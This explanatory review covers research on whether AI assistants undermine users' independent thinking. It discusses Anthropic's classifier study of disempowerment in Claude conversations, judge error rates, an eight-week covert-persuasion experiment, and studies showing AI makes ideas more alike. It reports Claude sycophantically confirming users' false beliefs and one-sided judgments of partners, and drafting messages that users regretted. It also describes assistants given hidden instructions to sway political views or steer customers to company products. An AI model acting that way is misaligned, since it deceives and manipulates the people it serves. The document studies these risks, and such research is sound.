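| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
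| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severity cut-off greatly affects the results. Action distortion potential is the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. Someone who looks only at the severe rates will conclude that people seldom let Claude act for them, but nearly one conversation in a hundred had moderate or severe action distortion potential.

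Topic matters even more. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures, including about 9.5 percent for relationships.) The rate was close to zero for software development, which came up in around 40 percent of conversations. An assistant's average rate depends heavily on what share of its conversations are about software, so researchers should compare assistants within each topic.

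The summaries show that in conversations rated as having reality distortion potential, Claude seldom invented facts. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, it treated glances and the timing of text messages as proof of love, or a technical glitch as proof of surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations tended to escalate because users built on each confirmation.

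In conversations with potential for value judgment distortion, Claude often judged people based only on the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Where there was potential for action distortion, it most often wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users nearly always asked for this help and rarely objected to it. A test for manipulative tactics would miss most of these conversations because Claude made no attempt to steer anyone.

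### How often the judge was right

All these figures depend on one Claude model's ratings of conversations with Claude. To check the ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. The person and the model agreed exactly on 74.3 percent of the ratings and were within one level of each other on 96.3 percent.

The second percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds. On a four-level scale, a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate. A judge that rated every moderate case severe would also be within one level on those cases, but would greatly inflate the rate of severe cases. Because only one person labelled the conversations, there is no way to know how often a second person would have disagreed.

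The 50 conversations also weren't typical. They were all in English, came from users who chose to rate a reply, and included extra cases that an earlier version of the judge had labelled severe. Adding these cases makes sense because a random 50 would probably contain none, but it means the check can't measure how often the judge raises false alarms in ordinary conversations.

The researchers tested the screening model separately on 5,000 rated conversations. It wrongly removed 11.7 percent of those in which the larger model found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This figure measures agreement between two Claude models, so it excludes cases that both missed.

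Some errors showed up in the summaries. The scale for "authority projection" is meant to detect users who treat the AI as their superior, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". It also flagged some conversations involving code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The researchers acknowledge these errors and warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Rare cases and false alarms

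Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of its flags if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the true rate of severe reality distortion potential is 0.076 percent. A hypothetical classifier catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of all other conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
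|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 1,683 flags are right, or about 41 percent. The classifier also makes the problem look more than twice as common as it is, since it flags 0.168 percent of conversations. In general, if $p$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of real cases caught and $f$ is the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, then

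$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

If the true rate were 1 percent, about 90 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The classifier could therefore work well for conversations about relationships and badly for those about spreadsheets.

The false-alarm rate for severe reality distortion in Sharma and colleagues' study must be lower than the 0.1 percent in this example, because their judge flagged only 0.076 percent of all conversations. Screening helped, because the judge scored only 110,233 conversations. But if the judge wrongly flagged just 1 percent of those, false alarms could account for nearly all of the roughly 1,140 severe cases. The check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. Even if the judge had made no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

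For a better check, researchers could draw 400 flagged conversations at random, mix them with unflagged ones, and have at least two people label them all without seeing the judge's ratings. If 164 of the 400 flags were right, the estimated share of correct flags would be 41 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36 to 46 percent.

Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain no more than one or two. Researchers should therefore take most of this sample from the likeliest places, such as conversations that the judge rated moderate or that the screening model only just rejected, and then adjust for having oversampled them. With both estimates, they can correct the overall rate:

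$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} \times \text{share of flags that are right}}{\text{share of real cases caught}}$$

In the example, this gives 0.168 × 0.41 ÷ 0.9, bringing the estimate back to about 0.076 percent. Error rates can differ between topics and languages, so researchers need to repeat the check for each group they compare.

Studying real conversations is difficult because somebody has to read them. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they did the study, but under its privacy rules they still could not view users' conversations without permission. Users who rate a reply share the conversation with the company, so the 50 test cases came from these rated conversations. Paying volunteers to donate a random selection of their chats would give a more typical sample, although people with the most to hide would probably not take part.

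### Why potential is not harm

Even perfectly accurate ratings of transcripts would not show how many people were disempowered. Suppose two women each ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, reply "perfect, I'll send this", and never mention it again. One decided to leave months ago and hates writing difficult messages. The other was unsure, and sends it because the draft sounds certain. The two transcripts could be identical, but only the second woman acted against her own judgment. A third woman might write the same reply, think about it overnight and delete the draft.

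The transcript also can't show whether many of the user's claims are true. In one group of flagged conversations, users described their spouses as abusive and Claude agreed with complete confidence. Claude had only one side of the story, so its certainty was unjustified. But some of those spouses probably were abusive, and Claude's reply may have strengthened their partners' true beliefs. The rating measures whether Claude had good grounds for what it wrote, not whether the user ended up with a false belief.

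Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what a user did in the next one. A person who asks for one script a day for a year could look like 365 people who each asked once. To find out what happened, researchers would need volunteers who describe their values beforehand, let the researchers follow their chats, and later answer questions about what they did.

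### Signs of actual harm

Users sometimes report back, and in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent), Claude Opus 4.5 found signs that they had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In about 270 others (0.018 percent), it found signs that users had acted against their own values. It found no cases of distorted value judgment.

Under the instructions, a case counted as action distortion only if the user had done something, regretted it, and linked it to Claude's influence. Regret about a decision they had merely discussed with Claude didn't count. In a typical case, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "you made me do stupid things". People who had adopted distorted beliefs cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and confronted supposed conspirators, but most of them showed no regret and still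 held those beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because most people who regret following advice won't return to tell the chatbot. Missed cases do lower the rates, but false alarms raise them, and the researchers checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in ten thousand, those errors would account for more than half of the cases at a rate of 0.018 percent. The examples are good evidence that such harm happens, but the rates are much less certain.

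### Who is most at risk

The other four scales measured "amplifying factors", features of the user's situation that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900.

Conversations in which any of these factors was stronger generally had more disempowerment potential. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when the factors were stronger, especially for authority projection and attachment.

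These links are useful for deciding which conversations to examine first, but they don't show that attachment or vulnerability causes disempowerment. The same model made every rating from the same transcript, so an intense conversation could have raised all of them. The definitions also overlap. A user who writes that Claude always knows best is projecting authority and may also be handing over moral judgment. A stronger test would measure people's vulnerability or attachment with a questionnaire before they use the chatbot, then have a judge who hasn't seen the answers rate their conversations.

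Even where the link is real, promoting independence isn't always the right response. The researchers point out that for someone in acute crisis, immediate safety should come first.

### A rise with several explanations

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by applying the same ratings to 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

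One possible explanation is that Claude changed. The increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. HumanAgencyBench gives mixed evidence. Compared with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 scored far lower on maintaining social boundaries (13 percent versus 89) and slightly lower on leaving decisions to the user (54 versus 58), but higher on correcting misinformation (71 versus 51). A model more willing to be a companion could attract more of the conversations the study flags, even if it is better at correcting misinformation.

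Another explanation is that people began using Claude for different things. The six topics with the most disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations. But disempowerment potential also increased within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing their problems. Signs of vulnerability increased a great deal, and it seems unlikely that people's lives became that much harder in a year.

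Finally, the kind of conversation that people rate may have changed. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation in one month. Of these, 300 are complaining about a failed answer, and 20 of the other 700 conversations have disempowerment potential, which is 2 percent of the total. A year later, a better model draws only 50 complaints, while the other 700 conversations stay the same. The rate is now 20 out of 750, or 2.7 percent, only because the model makes fewer mistakes. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76 to 84 percent during the study, which fits this explanation.

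To tell these explanations apart, a developer could rate a random sample of *all* conversations every month and store only the ratings. It could also send the same opening messages to old and new models. If the new model's replies were no worse, the increase would more likely come from the users or the sample.

### What users like and what serves them

About 80 percent of all ratings in the same feedback data were positive. The share was even higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. A company that uses satisfaction ratings to check whether its assistant respects people's independence could therefore reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

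The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings fell below average for distorted actions and value judgments but stayed above average for distorted beliefs. The low ratings for distorted actions are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified those cases by looking for regret. The result for value judgments is weak because they found no clear examples on which to test their classifier. The result for beliefs is more informative, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to be annoyed with the chatbot that confirmed it.

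Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, draw on psychological research that distinguishes people's stated long-term preferences from their immediate desires, which they often regret. A thumbs up given mid-conversation is better evidence of immediate desires. But the ratings don't prove that users were wrong to be pleased. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Some people may also, after careful thought, consistently want someone else to decide.

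The gap matters most when companies train models on user approval. Developers often train a **preference model** to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on their 360 synthetic conversations. They generated 32 replies to each and checked whether picking the highest-scoring replies increased disempowerment. It had little effect in either direction, though picking replies by raw user ratings might increase disempowerment more.

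One example shows how hard it can be to say which reply is better. At one in the afternoon, a user who has a report due at five, hasn't eaten and can't think straight asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to stop and eat. The first gives a series of orders, while the second adds that the user knows the situation better and asks what seems doable. The preference model gave a higher score to the first reply (0.84 against −0.14), which the study classed as supporting disempowerment. But a hungry, exhausted person may be better off with clear instructions than with another question.

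Users could help settle this, since the preference model's score and the study's label can't. A developer could ask a random sample of users how they feel about a conversation right after it, the next day and a month later, and whether they would want the same kind of reply again. If approval of ready-made break-up messages fell from 85 to 50 percent within a month, while approval of the lunch instructions stayed at 85, the developer would have a reason to treat the two requests differently. For false beliefs, the developer would have to check the facts instead, because users who still hold them may be just as satisfied a month later.

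## Whether laboratory results hold in everyday use and across a population

A result has **external validity** if it holds for other people, settings and times. Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to have conversations they might never have otherwise, and records of real conversations lack a control group. To check external validity, researchers can run a controlled experiment while people use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

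### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report an experiment of this kind. They built their own assistant, which could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, people used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

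- 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

A chatbot could be more persuasive in everyday use than in a survey experiment, because people know the assistant and hear its arguments repeatedly, or less persuasive, because the subject may never come up. The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm views on it and many ordinary subjects, such as jobs, taxes and automation, lead to it.

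At the end, everyone rated three statements about UBI on five-point scales. The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's side, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

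The 0.034 is statistically significant only under the one-sided test that the researchers had committed to in advance, which counts only movement in the intended direction. It is borderline under the usual two-sided test. Short surveys detected no effect in any of the eight weeks.

### How much persuasion people received

Velez and colleagues had expected universal basic income (UBI) to come up for nearly everyone in the treated group, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third. They then added an economics news story and a list of suggested topics to every participant's home screen. By the end, 40 percent of the treated group had still never seen the assistant mention UBI.

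If the hidden instructions had no effect on those people, the whole average shift came from the other 60 percent, and their average shift was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

standard deviations. Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, which requires at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for its assigned side. The instructions raised the share of people with such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. This version assumes that a neutral or half-hearted mention of UBI had no effect on anyone.

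Both adjusted figures are less than a fifth of 0.36, so the rarity of the subject can't explain the whole gap. But they estimate the effect of being exposed at all during the eight weeks, and the exposures were few and brief. People in the treated group averaged 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side. Only 44 percent had any, and those who did averaged between two and three. The assistant could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and a filter deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. The sentences naming UBI typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The adjusted figures therefore don't show what would happen if a familiar assistant argued at length.

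People also rated UBI immediately after the open conversation, whereas someone in the treated group might have last read about it weeks before the final survey. The hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of that survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. The researchers analyzed these subgroups only afterwards and had not assigned people to them at random, but fading persuasion would produce this pattern.

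Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden persuasion had so little effect, so nobody knows how much of the larger effect of 0.36 would have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted in Velez and colleagues' study, the 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, which is still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

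The researchers also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of the treated group with the highest predictions later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further. Velez and colleagues cite this as a sign that the message itself persuaded few people, but the test is too imprecise to show that. If each persuasive conversation had the same effect, it would be about 0.028 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 1.2), and the most exposed third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the least exposed, which is well within the confidence interval.

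A pilot study on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions shift opinions more when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers secretly told the assistant either to defend social media or to give a balanced account of it, then paid people to discuss the topic with it. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced version did. The difference was still 0.10 three weeks later, but after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

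### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies". Their evidence supports this for the case of a company that quietly promotes one policy its users seldom discuss. For predicting the effect of such a campaign on all users, 0.034 is a better starting point than 0.36.

For people who discuss the subject at length, 0.36 is the more relevant figure. Survey experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is, but the risk also depends on how many people have one. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude. The share of people who discuss elections can be much larger, because each person may have many conversations. If election conversations were spread evenly, someone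 who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about a one in three chance of discussing an election at least once. In practice, these conversations probably cluster among people who follow politics, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

Some features of the study made persuasion easier than normal. The researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, steered them towards economic subjects, and picked a policy on which opinions should shift easily. Persuasion was harder in other respects because the instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information. Of the almost five million voters the researchers invited, 4,423 enrolled, and those who took part were more Democratic and more likely to vote than voters in general.

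If a company pushed harder, users might notice. Even with so few mentions, people in the treated group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11), although both groups sent about the same number of messages.

The experiment left many kinds of influence untested. When someone asks for advice about a marriage or an illness, the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the subject, because the user already has. The assistant in the experiment also always argued against people's views, so the results can't show what eight weeks of flattery would do. The experiment didn't cover biased writing suggestions, a slight bias across hundreds of subjects, or years of use either.

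Velez and colleagues measured participants' opinions, but not their reasoning or their reliance on the assistant. A participant could have ended the study with the same view of UBI but less able to defend it, or more inclined to accept what the assistant told her. The control group also used a chatbot, so the experiment would have missed any effect that both versions shared, such as making users think more alike.

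### Measuring whether people become more alike

An average can hide convergence, just as it can hide the shifts in opposite directions that sycophancy produces. Suppose four people rate a policy at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. After a month of using the same assistant, they rate it at 40, 45, 55 and 60. Their ratings are now closer together, but the average is still 50.

The change shows up in the **variance**, the square of the standard deviation, which falls from 500 to 62.5 as the standard deviation falls from about 22 to 8. Variance can also mislead. If the four ratings were 10, 10, 90 and 90, the variance would be 1,600, even though the group would hold only two different opinions. Researchers should therefore look at the full distribution of answers.

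Ideas and essays have no natural scale, so researchers usually compare them in pairs. In this invented example, four parents each suggest a school fundraiser, and a teacher scores each idea out of ten:

| | Idea without AI | Score | Idea with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Quiz night | 5 | Sponsored walk with quiz stops | 7 |
| Jack | Plant sale | 4 | Sponsored walk in costume | 6 |
| Kofi | Repair stall | 6 | Sponsored walk by torchlight | 8 |
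| Lena | Talent show | 5 | Talent show with online tickets | 7 |

Every parent's idea improved by two points. To measure variety, give each pair of ideas a 1 if they share the same basic plan and a 0 if they don't, and then take the average:

$$\text{average pairwise similarity} = \frac{\text{sum of the similarities of all pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Four ideas make six pairs. Without AI, no two parents had the same plan, so the average is 0. With AI, three of the six pairs are both sponsored walks, so the average is 0.5. A school that needs one good fundraiser is better off, but a school that needs a different one each term now has two options instead of four, which no parent could tell from their own idea.

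To compare hundreds of texts, researchers use software that turns each one into an **embedding**, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since one unusual writer affects 99 of them. One solution is to shuffle the labels "AI" and "no AI" among the writers many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones.

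### What the experiments found

Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (*One Tool, One Taste?*, 2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built with the AI tool Lovable. Although each student worked for a different business and the grading rewarded original design, the researchers' software sorted 64 of the sites into six visual styles. Students who felt more in control of the design did not have more distinctive sites. The study can't show how much of the similarity the tool caused, because nobody built a site without AI, and Boussioux and colleagues cite research showing that websites had been growing more alike since 2007.

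Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, gave 1,053 first-year university students 45 minutes to recommend ways to promote a campus shop. Some had ChatGPT, some had a short lesson in causal reasoning, some had both, and a control group had neither. ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09, and made no detectable difference to how different each student's main idea was from everyone else's. The lesson made students' ideas more varied, whether or not they had ChatGPT, but did not raise their marks. Graders tended to give lower marks to unusual answers.

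The result on variety is less certain than the number of students suggests. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individuals, and only three classes had ChatGPT alone and three had neither. With so few classes, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of variety. OpenAI employees were among the authors, and in its summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company adds that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The experiment can't support that claim because, as Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge, it did not trace how students arrived at their answers.

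In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether the effect depends on what the AI contributes. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. One group wrote alone, another could choose from five AI-written metaphors, and a third wrote their own and had the AI suggest explanations for them. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others on the same subject. Higher numbers mean less variety.

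| | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but kept nearly all their variety when people supplied their own. Individual writers still had a reason to take the AI's ideas. Independent raters, who didn't know which metaphors involved AI, scored writers who received AI ideas 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for how apt and well explained their metaphors were. Native speakers who received AI ideas also gained nearly 5 points for novelty and surprise. This is the same problem as in the fundraiser example, now found in a real experiment, though the individual gains were much smaller.

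The two experiments may disagree because people used the AI differently. Dong and Yakura showed every writer in the second group five finished ideas, while Asirvatham and colleagues' students chose what to ask. Both experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so neither shows how current models affect people. Testing each new system is slow because researchers need new participants every time, as *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) also points out.

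AI can also pull opinions towards the middle. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took neither side. However, participants chose how heavily to use the AI, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

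Their other test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had drafted and revised in 2021, and had three AI models revise the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction even when the researchers had asked only for grammar corrections. In one case, a student had written that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits, and a model's grammar edit reversed that claim.

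Earlier experiments mostly found a loss of variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, in which raters judged AI-assisted stories more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another than those written without AI. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a reanalysis of toy designs in which only 6 percent of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of the ideas people produced without it. This was the most extreme result from several tasks, and the percentage depends on how similar two ideas have to be to count as the same.

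Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and variety may change as people keep using AI. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), AI agents' work on a creative task became less varied over time. Groups that mixed people and AI agents performed worse than the agents at first but gradually achieved both good performance and variety.

### Similar words or similar thoughts

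*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays can become more alike in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing. A single similarity score mixes these together, even though two people can express the same thought in different words or use similar words to make opposite points. To separate them, Dong and Yakura compared metaphors alone and then metaphors with their explanations. When the AI had suggested only the explanations, the metaphors remained varied, but the complete texts became more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern in 880,000 texts, in which writing became more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

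Computer code makes the distinction easier to study, because programmers can solve a problem in the same way but name everything differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to 2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers often choose 42, a joke from a comic novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out to 92 percent by May 2026. This is a large convergence, but hardly a loss of independent thinking, since choosing the number doesn't require any thought.

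Burtch then measured similarity in wording and in approach. Wording became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially in variable names and routine steps such as loading data. Burtch found no significant convergence in approach and suggests that programmers choose the main method themselves and leave the details to the AI. The same explanation would fit Dong and Yakura's result.

The evidence on approach is mixed, however. The average distance between entries shrank by an extra 0.0017 a month for wording and 0.0007 for approach. The confidence interval for approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. The "effective rank", roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's entries differ, gives a clearer result. It fell for wording but not for approach, and the interval for approach rules out a fall similar to the one for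 wording. But in contests where more of the code seemed to be AI-written, approaches were also closer together, by about half as much as wording. Programmers doing routine work might also leave more of the method to the AI than Kaggle entrants, who are rewarded for beating their rivals.

### When a similarity score measures length

Embeddings can also produce a false result because they can rate longer texts as more similar. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the writers and subjects were the same. That rise is eight times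 the effect in the original study.

Liu and Shu then replaced every Reddit comment with a random comment of about the same length, written by anyone at any time. The replacements preserved only the length of the original comments, but they still reproduced 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter, and the apparent change came when that decline stopped. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, they could no longer detect the difference.

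The test with random replacements takes little effort, and anyone who reports that AI has made writing more uniform should run it. The choice of embedding program also matters, because some are far more sensitive to length than others. Randomised experiments are safer than comparisons over time, but AI can still change how much people write. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. Liu and Shu still found the loss of variety with all three embedding programs they tried.

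The result reversed, however, when they applied a common correction that subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the remainder to a standard size. AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left mostly noise, and rescaling enlarged that noise until the stories looked more varied than the others. Burtch applied this correction to the average distances but not to the effective rank, which is another reason to give the effective rank more weight.

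### What similarity means for independent thinking

People may become more similar because they have learned the same things, as with the converging camps in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, so greater similarity doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking for themselves. Variety can also arise without independent thinking. Dong and Yakura made AI-generated metaphors more varied by increasing the randomness of the models' output, but at the highest setting one model produced gibberish for one word in seven.

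Similarity can still do harm, because people who use the same methods may make the same mistakes. Kaggle ranks entries on public data during a contest and on hidden data at the end. Burtch found that scores fell further on the hidden data in contests where the entries were more alike. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if many programmers had overlooked the same problems.

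A text written with AI includes the AI's words, so it can become more typical without any change in its author. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, but mainly because of the text the model added. The parts that people wrote themselves were as varied as before. *AI and jobs*, by contrast, describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis tools improved their play but led them towards similar opening moves. Players are not allowed to use these tools during a game, so the change was in how they played on their own.

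To tell these effects apart, researchers could run a withdrawal test that measures how much a group's essays vary. They would randomly assign people to write essays with or without AI for a term, then ask everyone to write about a new subject without it. If the AI group's essays were more alike than the other group's during the term but just as varied afterwards, the AI would have changed the essays but not the range of ideas people come up with. If the AI group's new essays were also more alike, in their arguments as well as their wording, the AI would have narrowed how the group thinks without it.

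## Designing a complete evaluation and judging one

To find out whether an AI system leaves people thinking for themselves, researchers have to combine several measures, because a persuasion experiment can miss a loss of skill and a test of unaided skill can miss manipulation. They also have to make most of the important choices before recruiting participants.

Suppose a pension company wants to offer its members a chatbot that helps them choose an investment fund. Some of the funds belong to the company and charge higher fees. A regulator hires a research team to evaluate the chatbot, and the team works in this order:

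1. Name the people, the task and the definition of independent thinking.
2. Choose what the control group will do.
3. Choose at least one measure each of belief change, manner of influence, checking and unaided ability.
4. Decide when to follow up.
5. Calculate how many people the study needs, and preregister the plan.
6. Run the study and report every result.

The participants should be members who have to choose a fund this year, because volunteers with no pension at stake may care less about the answer. Few members want to become experts on funds, so the team adopts Carter and Levy's view that people can rely on others as long as their trust depends on how good the source is. The team will count it as a loss if chatbot users become worse than the control group at telling good advice from bad. If the users were trainee financial advisers, the team would give more weight to what they can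 do alone.

### Each control condition answers a different question

In this invented example, 60 percent of members who use the chatbot choose one of the company's own funds. The chatbot's effect depends on what the other members use:

| Control group uses | Chose a company fund | Chatbot's effect (points) | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | +20 | Does the chatbot change what members choose? |
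| A leaflet with the same facts | 50% | +10 | What does conversation add to the information? |
| A search engine | 52% | +8 | What changes if members stop searching and ask the chatbot? |
| A human adviser | 63% | −3 | Does the chatbot steer members more than an adviser does? |
| The same AI without the company's instructions | 45% | +15 | How much do the company's instructions matter? |

The company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot steers members less than a human adviser does, and a critic could truthfully reply that it raises sales of the company's funds by half compared with no help. The right comparison depends on what the chatbot would replace. If it would replace a telephone adviser, the regulator needs the comparison with human advisers, although advisers who earn commission set a low standard. If most members currently choose alone, the regulator needs the comparison with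 no help.

Each comparison also has its own weakness. Members with no help may spend less time thinking about their pension, so the team should ask them to spend as long on the decision as the chatbot users do. A leaflet rarely contains the same facts as a conversation. The team could match them more closely by giving each leaflet reader the facts from one chatbot user's conversation, without the dialogue. A comparison with another AI can't detect effects that both systems share.

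### Four measures in one study

| What the team measures | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Ratings of each fund, and the fund the member chooses | Before the chat (ratings only), right after it and three months later |
| Manner of influence | False claims, undisclosed fees and false urgency in the conversations | During the chat |
| Checking | How often members accept right advice and reject wrong advice | In a separate session |
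| Unaided ability | Comparing two unfamiliar funds without AI | Before the chat and three months later |

The test of whether people check the chatbot's answers needs separate participants because it uses planted errors. Someone who notices one will probably trust the chatbot less afterward, which would distort the other results.

The follow-up date should suit the decision. If members can switch funds for free within three months, the team should question them just before that period ends, while they can still act on a change of mind. A loss of skill may take longer to appear, so the team might repeat the unaided test after a year.

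Researchers can reuse the materials from Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, which the company has released (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). They would still have to add tests of whether people check the AI's answers and what people can do without its help.

### How many people to recruit

A study's **power** is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power with a two-sided 5 percent test. When the outcome is a score, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is about

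$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Adjusting the final scores for the starting scores reduces this number. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$, the team can multiply $n$ by $1 - r^2$, which is 0.36 when $r$ is 0.8.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | With a baseline measure correlated at 0.8 |
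|---|---|---|
| 0.36, as in one open conversation about basic income | 121 | 44 |
| 0.20, as in the second fractions experiment | 393 | 141 |
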